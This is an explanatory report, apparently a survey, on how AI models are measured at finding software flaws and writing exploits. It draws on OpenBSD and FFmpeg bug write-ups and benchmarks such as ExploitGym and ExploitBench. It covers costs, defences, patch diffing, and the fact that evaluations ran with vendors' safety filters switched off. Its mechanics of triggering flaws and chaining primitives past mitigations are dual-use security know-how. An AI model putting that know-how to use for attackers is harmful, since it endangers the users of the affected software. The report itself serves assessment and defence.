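Carlini and colleagues compared Mythos Preview directly with older models. They ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, and Mythos Preview caused 595. The gap was much wider for the most serious crashes, which are closer to exploits. Fuzzers had already tested these projects, so many of the crashes probably come from bugs the fuzzers had missed.

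Later models have found many more flaws. According to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox and showed that 30 known ones were more serious than previously thought. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) presented attacks on Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux that started from flaws found by an unreleased model.

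OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, describes the largest search with a published price. In one run on the Linux kernel, which cost $1.2 million in model use, OpenAI's system confirmed 948 vulnerabilities that let someone who can already run programs on a machine take full control of it. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, calculates roughly $1,280 per vulnerability and reports that the agents built a working exploit for each. The test for each finding was whether it gave full control of the machine, which is stronger confirmation than a crash. InternetUA reports that the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 exploits with the same setup.

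### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw, since patched, let anyone crash an OpenBSD machine over the network. It arose from two errors that each looked harmless alone.

Computers number the bytes they send over the internet so that the receiver can report what has arrived. If some data goes missing, the receiver can acknowledge the ranges it has, and the sender then resends only the gaps. OpenBSD keeps a list of these gaps. When an acknowledgement arrives, OpenBSD removes the filled gaps from the list and adds a new one at the end if necessary.

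The first error was that OpenBSD checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but did not check the start. This seldom matters, because acknowledging bytes -5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

The second error was in the list of gaps. If one acknowledgement removed the only gap and also called for a new one, OpenBSD tried to attach the new entry to the one it had just deleted, and crashed. This seemed impossible because the range would have to start at or before the gap and also after the last byte the receiver had acknowledged, which lies beyond the gap.

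But the byte numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 2 comes after 11 if the times are close together, but 7 could be before or after 1. OpenBSD's comparison of two byte numbers was likewise reliable only if they were less than about two billion apart, as genuine numbers always are. The missing check allowed an attacker to give a start about two billion away. Both comparisons then came out wrong, and OpenBSD concluded that the start was before the gap and after the last acknowledged byte.

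A reviewer who found either error could reasonably have dismissed it. To find the vulnerability, someone had to notice that the first error made the second reachable. Human reviewers had missed the vulnerability since 1998, though nobody knows how many had studied that part of the code closely.

### Under $50 or under $20,000

Carlini and colleagues report that the run that found this flaw cost under $50, and that it was one of a thousand runs on OpenBSD that cost under $20,000 in total. They warn that the smaller figure makes sense only in hindsight. Nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so anyone looking for the flaw had to be ready to pay for all of them.

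If a run costs c and finds the flaw with probability p, the expected cost of finding it is c/p. With an average of $20 per run and one success in a thousand runs, that is $20,000. This budget doesn't guarantee success, because the chance that n runs all miss is (1 – p)ⁿ, which is about 37% for a thousand runs if p is 0.001. A single success is very weak evidence for p, and the runs were not identical, since each concentrated on a different file. Someone who already knew the right file might have needed only a few runs.

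The thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40, the average cost was at most $500 per finding, which is the fairer figure for someone who would accept any flaw. But the crash was the most critical flaw the team found in OpenBSD, so an attacker who wanted to take over OpenBSD machines remotely would have spent up to $20,000 without finding a suitable flaw.

For comparison, splitting Ablon and Bogart's labour cost by time gave about $17,300 for a person to find a flaw that later became a working exploit. So it isn't clear that the model was cheaper at finding exploitable flaws in OpenBSD, although OpenBSD is an unusually hard target. OpenAI's Linux figure is much lower, at $1,280 for the flaw and the exploit together, but those flaws help only an attacker who already has some access to the machine. The OpenBSD and Linux figures leave out the salaries of the people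 who built the systems and checked the results.

### Real but hardly useful

Researchers have thoroughly fuzzed FFmpeg, which is software for playing and converting video, and have published papers on how to fuzz it. Mythos Preview still found a 16-year-old flaw in how FFmpeg handles H.264, a very common video format.

A frame of H.264 video consists of one or more slices. FFmpeg numbers the slices and keeps a table showing which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The table only has room for numbers up to 65,535, and FFmpeg uses 65,535 to mean "no slice here yet". If a frame contains 65,536 slices, the last one is also numbered 65,535, because the count starts at zero. FFmpeg then treats an empty place beside the picture as part of that slice, writes outside its allocated memory and crashes.

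Automated tests had already run the faulty line of code, according to Anthropic, but the line fails only when a frame has a particular number of slices, in the tens of thousands. Normal video has only a handful per frame, and a random change to a video file is very unlikely to produce that many. A model that reads the code can detect that the counter goes higher than the table allows and then construct a frame that reaches the limit.

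This is good evidence that models find flaws that fuzzers miss. But the flaw is nearly useless to an attacker, because it allows them to write only a few bytes outside the proper memory, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. It still counts as one zero-day, the same as a flaw that gives an attacker control of the whole machine. The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000 and also uncovered several other flaws that the team considers important.

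### Known flaws and new ones

Testers can ask a model to find flaws that people have already discovered or to find new ones. With known flaws, testers have an answer key and can count what the model missed, but the model's training data may describe those flaws. When Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of old Firefox vulnerabilities, Ben Asher and colleagues could not tell how much of this was memorization, so they asked it to find new ones in the current version.

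A model cannot have memorized a flaw that nobody had described. But when testers have a model search for new flaws, they don't know how many the code contains. They can measure how many of the model's reports are correct, but not what share of the flaws it found. If a model finds 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, those may be nearly all of them or a small fraction. When it finds nothing, testers can't tell whether the model is weak or the code is sound.

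*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test with known flaws. It contains 344 vulnerabilities from the Linux kernel and from V8 and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. The agent gets the source code, the part of it to search, the type of vulnerability and the type of error to expect. It then has 90 minutes to write an input that triggers the flaw, without using a fuzzer. Lee and colleagues built the test cases largely automatically, whereas other tests that use real published flaws, such as ZeroDayBench, require people to construct them.

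| Model | V8 (103 flaws) | SpiderMonkey (104) | Linux (137) | All (344) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48% | 44% | 77% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 25% | 53% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 28% | 39% | 31% |
| GLM-5 | 2% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Lee and colleagues say agents scored higher on Linux because they could reach the flaws more directly. Programs request services from the kernel through a fixed set of commands, so the agent has to find the right commands and the right order. In a browser, the agent must write JavaScript that takes the engine through several rounds of automatic optimisation and into one particular faulty state.

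The 90-minute time limit affects the ranking. Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 208 of the 344 tasks. It solved about 73% of those it finished, compared with 60% for GPT-5.5, although the tasks it finished may have been the easier ones. Lee and colleagues rank the models by the share of all tasks solved, which is reasonable when every model has the same time limit. But their ranking doesn't show that GPT-5.5 would be almost twice as good for an attacker who can let a model run for a week.

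The grading method matters even more. If any crash counts, GPT-5.5 gets credit for 58 flaws in V8 instead of 49, and Opus 4.6 for 42 instead of 23, because many inputs crash the program through an unrelated bug. Other tests have required the input to crash the old version and run cleanly on the patched one. This stricter rule would have rejected 204 of the 464 correct solutions across all the models, in some cases because the patched version still stopped with a harmless error. Lee and colleagues ran each input on the vulnerable, patched and latest versions and had a language model judge the evidence. The model accepted 455 solutions, four of them wrongly, and missed 13 correct ones.

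Even so, 58% is not the chance that GPT-5.5 would find a given zero-day. As in Zhu and colleagues' test, every task contained a flaw, and here the agents also knew its type. But stronger models soon became available, and agents that failed a task might have succeeded on another run. All the flaws were public, so some of the successes may come from memory. However, work on the test also uncovered three real flaws that were not part of it, including a V8 sandbox escape for which Google paid $20,000. Two of the three were zero-days and the other was a duplicate.

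The results also show how hard it is to measure vulnerability discovery without an answer key. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Testers could estimate the total number of flaws in the same way, using two models' findings as the two catches. In SpiderMonkey, GPT-5.5 found 46 flaws and Opus 4.6 found 29, including 20 that GPT-5.5 also found, which gives an estimate of 46 × 29 / 20, or about 67 flaws in total. The true number was 104. The estimate is too low because some flaws are hard for both models to find. Similar estimates for undiscovered flaws in real software would probably be too low as well.

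### False alarms, duplicates and severity

Models now raise far fewer false alarms than o3 did in 2025, but the rates depend on who checks the findings and what they count as real. InfoQ (2026) quotes a developer who put his false-alarm rate below 20% for his own work with Opus 4.6. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo pointed out that models increasingly filter the reports themselves, by using a second run to discard any finding whose crash it can't reproduce. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had not had time to check several hundred possible Linux crashes.

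Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source projects by 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those to be real. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reported an earlier count, in which reviewers had accepted 90.6% of 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical.

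The 94.2% is not a reliable estimate for all 37,966 candidates, because the firms have reviewed only a sixth of them and prioritised those that seemed most serious. The rate also includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code.

Anthropic has marked more than 1,600 of the 7,349 findings on its public ledger, over a fifth, as duplicates. According to its *About this dashboard* (2026), a duplicate is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the 37,966 candidates may well include many repeats. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review from a security company, instead takes the duplicates as a sign that others are finding the same flaws first.

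VulnCheck's stronger evidence comes from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its maintainers had assessed 25 of 34 reports from an Anthropic scanner that leaves maintainers to check its findings. They concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. The evidence covers only one very thoroughly searched project, and a rejected report can still describe an ordinary bug, but it suggests that the accuracy of reviewed findings is a poor guide to the accuracy of unreviewed ones. Curl had already stopped paying for bug reports because it was receiving so much AI-generated spam, although AISLE was sending it genuine vulnerabilities at the same time.

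Severity ratings are another source of disagreement. Carlini and colleagues had professional reviewers examine 198 of Mythos Preview's reports. The reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. This agreement is impressive, and the sampling error is only about four percentage points. But if most of the reports had the same rating, two assessors would often agree by chance, and reviewers who saw the model's rating first may have leaned towards it. The figures also don't show whether the maintainers, who know best how people use their software, would agree.

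Human review is the step that limits how fast Anthropic can report its findings. An attacker has less to check, because they can stop at the first flaw that suits their purpose. They also don't need to write a report or persuade a maintainer. False alarms therefore slow defenders more than attackers, at least when the attacker has an oracle to pick out the promising findings.

### What people would have found anyway

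Counting the flaws a model finds overstates its uplift, because people with older tools would have found some of them. For example, another researcher had independently found the WordPress flaw that Pizzey's system discovered. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that a third of the Linux flaws in OpenAI's search were already under public discussion. Excluding them raises the cost per vulnerability from about $1,280 to $1,900.

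*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the clearest comparison. It compares large American technology firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms that did not. Relative to the comparison firms, those with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and disclosed about 150% more high-impact ones. Some of the increase may have come from other changes, such as extra staff for the search or other AI tools that the comparison firms lacked. Still, the result suggests the model helped even companies that already had large security teams and good fuzzers.

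Independent researchers, who sell their findings to the firms, reported about half as many flaws as before in the software of firms with access to the model. The model had probably found some of the flaws they would have reported. But the researchers reported more flaws in other firms' software. If some of those firms were in Mosk's comparison group, the additional reports raised the figure for firms without access, and the model's true effect was larger than the estimate.

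## Measuring exploit development

Attackers usually want more than a crash. To steal files or install ransomware, they need the program to keep running and follow their instructions. Getting from a crash to that point takes several more steps. A model that is good at finding flaws can fail at any of them, so exploit development needs its own tests.

### From a crash to control

In the example of the 64-character name, a much longer name made of random letters sends the program to a meaningless place in memory, and it crashes. To take control, an attacker has to replace the address of the next instruction with the address of code they can use. They must know where that code is in memory and put exactly the right bytes in the right place, without damaging anything the program needs in the meantime.

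Most flaws in modern software give an attacker much less than this one. For example, a flaw may only let an attacker read a few bytes past the end of an object. The attacker first makes this effect repeatable, which turns it into an exploit primitive. They then use it to obtain stronger primitives, ideally the ability to read and write any memory the program can reach. With those, the attacker can redirect the program (hijack its control flow) and make it run code of their choice.

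*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 went through these steps in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model started from a five-line script that crashed a test build of the engine. In the ordinary build, the script caused only a harmless error, so it wasn't obvious there was anything to exploit. GPT-5.4 worked out which part of the script mattered and wrote a variant that made the ordinary build read past the end of an object. It extended this to reading any memory in the process, located some standard functions, and got the engine to call one of them. Several defences were off at the time, and with them on, GPT-5.4 could no longer run its code.

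### What each defence denies the attacker

Mitigations leave the flaw in place but deny the attacker something they need to exploit it. Memory randomisation, for example, loads a program's code and data at different addresses each time the program starts, so an attacker who can overwrite an address doesn't know what to replace it with. Operating systems can do the same for the kernel each time the machine boots.

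A stack canary is a secret value that helps a program detect when an attacker has overwritten a return address, the location where the program continues after finishing a function. The canary sits in front of the return address, so an overflow that reaches the address normally changes the canary too. The program checks the canary before it jumps, and stops if the value is wrong.

Sandboxes limit what the attacker can reach after taking over part of a program. In Chrome, the V8 heap sandbox confines corrupted JavaScript objects to one region of memory, and a second sandbox keeps the whole engine in a process with very few permissions.

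Because of these defences, an attacker often needs several flaws. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a Linux flaw that lets an attacker write to kernel memory. With randomisation on, the attacker doesn't know what they are overwriting, so they need a second flaw that lets them read memory first. Mythos Preview built nearly a dozen Linux exploits that combined two, three or four flaws. All of its working Linux exploits required the attacker to already be able to run programs on the machine. The model also found kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, but it did not produce a working exploit for any of them in several thousand runs.

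A defence that people assume is present can also be missing. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw, now public, in the FreeBSD operating system's file-sharing server, and wrote an exploit that gave anyone on the internet full control of the machine. The server accepted up to 400 bytes for a space with room for 96. A canary would normally have caught the overflow, but FreeBSD's settings added canaries only to functions that store text, and the vulnerable function stored numbers. FreeBSD also doesn't randomise the location of its kernel. Carlini and colleagues say they might have dismissed the flaw as unexploitable from reading the code alone.

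Language models are expected to weaken some defences more than others. Some mitigations mainly make exploitation tedious, and a model can get through tedious work quickly. Address randomisation is a harder barrier, because an attacker can't make up for a missing memory address with patience alone.

### ExploitGym

ExploitGym contains 898 real flaws that developers have since patched: 520 in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and a proof of vulnerability, but not the patch. The agent then has two hours to find a way to run code with privileges it shouldn't have.

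To check this, the test generates a secret text, called a flag, and stores it where only such code can read it. A second agent then reads the record of the run and judges whether the exploit used the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human labels on 58 runs. One agreed with the humans on all 58 and the other on 56.

In the main runs, with the defences off, Mythos Preview exploited 17% of the flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 13%. The last column shows how many of its successes each model could repeat with standard defences on.

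| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All (898) | Repeated with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

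For the best models, V8 was not substantially harder to exploit than ordinary programs, although Wang and colleagues write that it was. Mythos Preview exploited 21% of the flaws in both groups, and ordinary programs account for more successes only because the test has nearly three times as many of them. The kernel was harder for Mythos Preview, which exploited 6% of the flaws there, but not much harder for GPT-5.5, which exploited 11% there and 14% in ordinary programs. Kernel exploits are difficult partly because everything running on the machine shares the kernel's memory, which makes the layout hard to predict, and partly because a crashed kernel leaves few clues about what went wrong.

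Nobody knows the maximum possible score, since some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Together, the models exploited 239 flaws, including those exploited in some six-hour runs. Opus 4.7 and Gemini often stopped early because they had classified a flaw as unexploitable, which helps explain why Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues tested two models for six hours. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview, the stronger model, was still adding exploits well after two hours.

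The defences stopped about 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82% of GPT-5.5's. Some of this drop may be chance, because an agent can solve a task once and fail the same task on the next try, but the drop is too large and too consistent across models for chance to explain most of it. Mythos Preview's V8 exploits were the most likely to keep working, with 17 of 38 still succeeding, compared with 25 of its 107 exploits for ordinary programs.

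Attackers can use any flaw that lets them in, so exploits of unintended flaws matter too. If these are counted, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, and the gap between them almost disappears. When an agent exploited an unintended flaw, it had usually noticed a more powerful flaw close to the one it was studying. However, the test uses old versions of software, so the models may have known about some of these other flaws from training.

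GPT-5.5's runs cost $34.55 on average, or about $260 for each intended flaw it exploited. If runs cost the same with the defences on, the cost per flaw rises to just under $1,500. In RAND's study of professional developers, the labour cost of writing an exploit was roughly $12,700. But the developers' exploits had to work reliably against real targets, while an ExploitGym agent can reset the target and retry any number of times within its two hours.

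These scores also depend on special access, because OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off their safety filters under programmes for approved researchers. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's standard filters back on, the filters blocked GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88% of tasks, and the model made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. The check used ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show how well the filters would work against someone who disguised the request.

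### The ladder in ExploitBench

ExploitGym gives a failed attempt the same score whether the model was one step from success or made no progress. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) instead divides exploitation into 16 steps, grouped into five levels, and uses software to check each step. For example, to test whether an exploit can read memory at any address, the grader places a random number in memory that the exploit must retrieve. The grader repeats this test three times with different memory layouts, so an exploit that relies on a fixed address fails.

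The test covers 41 known flaws in V8, with the heap sandbox and other standard defences on. The agent gets the patch instead of a proof of vulnerability. It has three runs of 300 turns each, where a turn is one round of thinking and one action. The table shows the number of flaws on which each model reached each level in at least one run.

| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Primitives inside the sandbox | Primitives outside the sandbox | Code execution |
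|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly every model reached the faulty code, unsurprisingly, since the patch shows where it is. The publicly available models got no further than the edge of the sandbox. GPT-5.5 escaped the sandbox using two of the flaws, and with one of them it later achieved code execution when run in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, at a cost of $17.80.

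Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview met no boundary on the ladder, but this is true only of the 21 flaws on which it left the sandbox. On 14 of the 35 flaws where it had primitives inside the sandbox, it too got no further. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds the results of a second set of runs, in which the software reminded the model to use its remaining turns well. Across both sets, Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws.

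Some of Mythos Preview's exploits were unusually good. For one flaw, it wrote an exploit that worked almost always, while those that people had published worked only some of the time. Lee, a V8 specialist, had discussed the same approach with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had rejected it as too complex. Reliability matters a lot to an attacker who may get only one attempt, as the NSA found with early versions of EternalBlue.

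Mythos Preview's runs cost $204 on average, so three runs on each of the 41 flaws cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw on which it achieved code execution. When it escaped the sandbox, it took a little over two hours on average to do so. Even on a well-defended target, the model did in hours a kind of work that took RAND's developers a median of 22 days, although their exploits were ready for use. Lee and Brumley didn't grade whether an exploit would work if the attacker didn't know the target's exact software version, or whether it would escape detection.

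### Primitives in Linux and Windows

An attacker who controls the kernel controls the whole machine. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) tested agents on 40 known kernel flaws, half in Linux and half in Windows. In each of 45 tasks, the agent had to achieve one particular primitive, such as learning where the kernel is in memory or writing a chosen value to a chosen address. It always got a description of the flaw and the patch. The researchers ran every task with and without a proof of vulnerability, so the study also measures how much the proof helps.

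The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, achieved the primitive in 15 of the 45 tasks without the input and in 31 with it. ExploitGym always supplies such an input, so its scores probably overstate how well a model would do from a written description alone.

Even without the input, the models often triggered the flaw but failed to achieve the primitive. On the 25 Linux tasks, Opus 4.6 caused a kernel fault in 21 and achieved the primitive in 14, while GPT-5.4 did so in 17 and five. Counting only crashes would have made the two models look much closer than they were.

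Windows was much harder for the agents. Opus 4.6 achieved one of 20 primitives without the input and eight with it. Microsoft doesn't publish Windows' source code, so the agents had to work from the compiled program. But every Windows task also required the agent to write to a chosen address, which no Linux task did, so the study can't show how much of the difference comes from the missing source code.

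Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five more times on the Linux tasks with the input supplied. It solved between 8 and 13 of the 25 tasks in each run, but 21 at least once across the runs. Attackers can usually repeat a failed run, so scores from a single attempt, including ExploitGym's, underestimate what a patient attacker would achieve. The software around the model made a similar difference. With the same prompts and tools for working on the kernel, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 of the 25 tasks in Claude Code but only 10 in OpenCode, an open-source alternative.

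A primitive is only a step toward a full exploit. Opus 4.6 achieved 23 of 25 Linux primitives when it had the input, but in ExploitGym, where it also had an input, it fully exploited one of 193 kernel flaws. The two sets of flaws differ, and ExploitGym's may include many that nobody could exploit. Still, the gap is so large that much of the difficulty probably lies in combining primitives to take over the machine.

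### Firefox and the crash scale

Anthropic used a test on Firefox's JavaScript engine to show how much better Mythos Preview was than Opus 4.6 at developing exploits. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 turned the flaws it had found into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. According to *Firefox 147*, a page summarising Mythos Preview's system card, there were 250 trials, five for each of 50 types of crash. So Mythos Preview succeeded in 72% of trials and Opus 4.6 in 0.8%.

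But nearly all of the 181 successful runs independently ended up using the same two flaws, according to *Section 3*, another page of the same summary. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview's rate of full code execution fell from 72% to 4%, although the model still gained partial control in about four-fifths of the trials.

The comparison between the models still holds, because Opus 4.6 had the same two flaws available and could hardly exploit them. An attacker who recognises the best flaw in a set of crashes also doesn't need the rest. But the 72% is a poor estimate of the chance that Mythos Preview can exploit a given Firefox flaw. The trials also left out the process sandbox that surrounds the engine in the real browser.

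In Anthropic's test on open-source projects, models had to find a flaw and exploit it as fully as possible. Anthropic graded the results on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 got as far as the third step, and only once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step on ten separate, fully patched programs. That is only about one in 700 of the entry points, but each result came from a single run.

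### Newer models and newer flaws

Scores have risen quickly since those tests. The figures below come from *GPT-6 Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026 to introduce the model of that name. The last column shows scores on a version of ExploitBench that OpenAI built from 20 serious V8 flaws, all less than about three months old.

| Model | ExploitGym | ExploitBench | ExploitBench with recent flaws |
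|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 30.4% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 28.4% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 70% | – |

The best score on ExploitGym rose from 17% to 42% in about four months. The newer runs had more time, either six hours or no limit, but this probably explains only a small part of the rise. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5.5 as solving 129 of 869 tasks (15%) in six hours, barely more than the 13% it solved in two hours. It also lists GPT-5.6 Sol as solving 293 tasks (34%), while OpenAI reports 30%, so differences of a few percentage points between models may not mean much.

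ExploitBench can no longer distinguish between the best models, now that one of them has a perfect score. Older tests had the same problem. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* noted that many of the first comparisons between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 used tests that both models had nearly solved, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at writing exploits.

The drop from 100% to 39% on recent flaws casts doubt on all tests that use old ones. OpenAI built the new version because the model might have learned about the older flaws in training (*Path to Astra*, 2026). That may well account for part of the drop, but the recent flaws are probably also harder to exploit. The original 41 came from a public tracker of V8 exploits, so people had probably already exploited many of them, whereas OpenAI says that some of the 20 recent ones may not allow code execution at all. The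 limit of 300 turns also lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The model kept reaching that limit and scored 5.5%, but it scored 11.5% with looser limits.

Astra's 39% on recent flaws is arguably more impressive than its 100%, because few explanations or exploits can have existed for flaws that new. The model also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit.

### Weaker and open-weight models

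Companies can put filters around models that run on their own servers, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without them, so it matters how far open-weight models are behind. In the first ExploitGym results, from May 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.1 exploited four of 898 flaws and refused to try in 23 cases. The other tests from that year had similar results. Kimi K2.6 never achieved a primitive in ExploitBench's main runs, and in Jang and colleagues' kernel tasks, Kimi K2.5 and Gemma 4 achieved none without a proof of vulnerability and at most two with one.

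The gap then narrowed sharply. Wang, Guo and colleagues report that GLM-5.2 exploited 39 of 869 flaws in ExploitGym and GLM-5.3 exploited 130, when both ran in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 exploited about as many as GLM-5.3, at 129.

With software designed for exploit writing, Wang, Guo and colleagues raised the totals to 79 for GLM-5.2 and 157 for GLM-5.3. They tested GLM-5.2 on only 225 of the tasks and GLM-5.3 on 485, all selected by security experts on their team, so the success rates of 35% and 32% are not comparable with other models' scores. GLM-5.3 solved 17 of the 25 selected kernel tasks, while GPT-5.5 had solved 22 of all 193, which suggests that the experts picked tasks that looked feasible. The totals are more informative, since testing the remaining tasks could only have increased them. However, the runs lasted up to eight hours, and the software gave the models expert knowledge about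 exploitation that they would not have had in Claude Code.

The runs with GLM-5.3 cost $20.91 on average, or about $65 per exploited flaw in the selected tasks. An attacker who can't get past a company's filters can therefore write some exploits cheaply with an open-weight model. But ExploitGym's defences are off by default. In May, they stopped more than four-fifths of the exploits written by GPT-5.5, a model of similar ability.

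### From components to whole products

Most of these benchmarks test a single component. ExploitGym and ExploitBench run V8 from a command line, and Cheng and colleagues compare full control of V8 to taking over one browser tab. To take over the computer, the attacker would still have to escape the browser's process sandbox, and would usually need another flaw in the operating system.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview needed some help to get that far. Carlini and colleagues write that it found flaws in several browsers and built the first part of the exploits by itself, then worked with researchers to extend them. One resulting web page let the attacker write to the operating system's kernel as soon as someone visited it. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, built a chain of exploits for Chrome in six days with a publicly available model.

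By September, OpenAI had reported that Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into a full exploit chain. Opening a file in the browser was enough for the exploit to escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer. In a separate attack on an operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control. Experts led these assessments, and OpenAI's announcement omits the success rate, cost and amount of human help. The results therefore show that such exploits are possible, but not how often a model would succeed.

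Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates on its FrontierCyber test, which uses real software and hardware without planted flaws or a prepared route. The model may have to discover a new vulnerability as well as exploit it. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". Astra's lead over Sol is much larger here than on ExploitGym, perhaps because improvements at each step compound when a model has to complete several in a row.

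## Comparing zero-days with flaws that already have a patch

Tests of vulnerability discovery measure how well a model finds unknown flaws, but an attacker can skip that search by waiting for developers to patch a flaw and then studying the patch. The hypothetical attack described earlier took 130 days, 90 of them spent finding the flaw. An attacker who instead spent five days studying a patch would finish in 45 days, even without a model. An evaluation that counts only zero-days does not cover this faster route.

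### What an attacker can learn from a patch

A patch changes the code that contains the flaw, so anyone who compares the old and new versions of the program can see where the flaw was. Security researchers call this patch diffing. In the earlier example of the 64-character name, the patched version might have a new check that rejects longer names. An attacker who sees the check can infer that the old version accepts them. The attacker still has to work out how to get a long name to that part of the program and how to turn the overflow into an exploit.

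An attacker can read a patch to open-source software line by line. Microsoft and many other companies publish only the compiled program, as machine instructions. A decompiler can turn these back into something like source code, but without most of the names and structure that help people understand it. An update may also change many functions for reasons unrelated to security. Finding the change that fixes the flaw, and working out the flaw from it, could therefore take a specialist weeks.

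Researchers have tried to automate exploit writing since at least 2008. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the tools from before machine learning as precise and effective, but says that a tool built for one type of flaw rarely worked on another. Language models are much less specialised.

### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

Xiao and colleagues tested how well Claude models turn patches into exploits with their safeguards switched off. For Firefox, they used 18 JavaScript engine patches from two releases in February and March 2026. For each patch, the model received the source code changes, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and builds of the engine from before and after the fix, both with AddressSanitizer. It had no internet access. The team also removed the tests that Mozilla had published with the fixes. Those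 tests could have helped a real attacker trigger the flaws.

The Windows test used 21 kernel flaws, all from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. Each flaw could let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. The model got the compiled program from before and after the patch, a decompiled version, a list of the functions that had changed, and Microsoft's short public advisory. It could test its ideas on a Windows machine set up to crash at the first memory error.

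The models had three attempts to crash the program through each flaw, and three more to turn a crash into an exploit. A Firefox exploit had to read a secret file that JavaScript can't normally reach, and a Windows exploit had to gain the privileges of SYSTEM, the account with full control. The table shows the results for the two best models. The time for the slowest Windows exploit comes from Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*.

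| | Firefox (18 flaws) | Windows (21 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, Mythos Preview | 14 | 18 |
| Crashes, Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 15 |
| Exploits, Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
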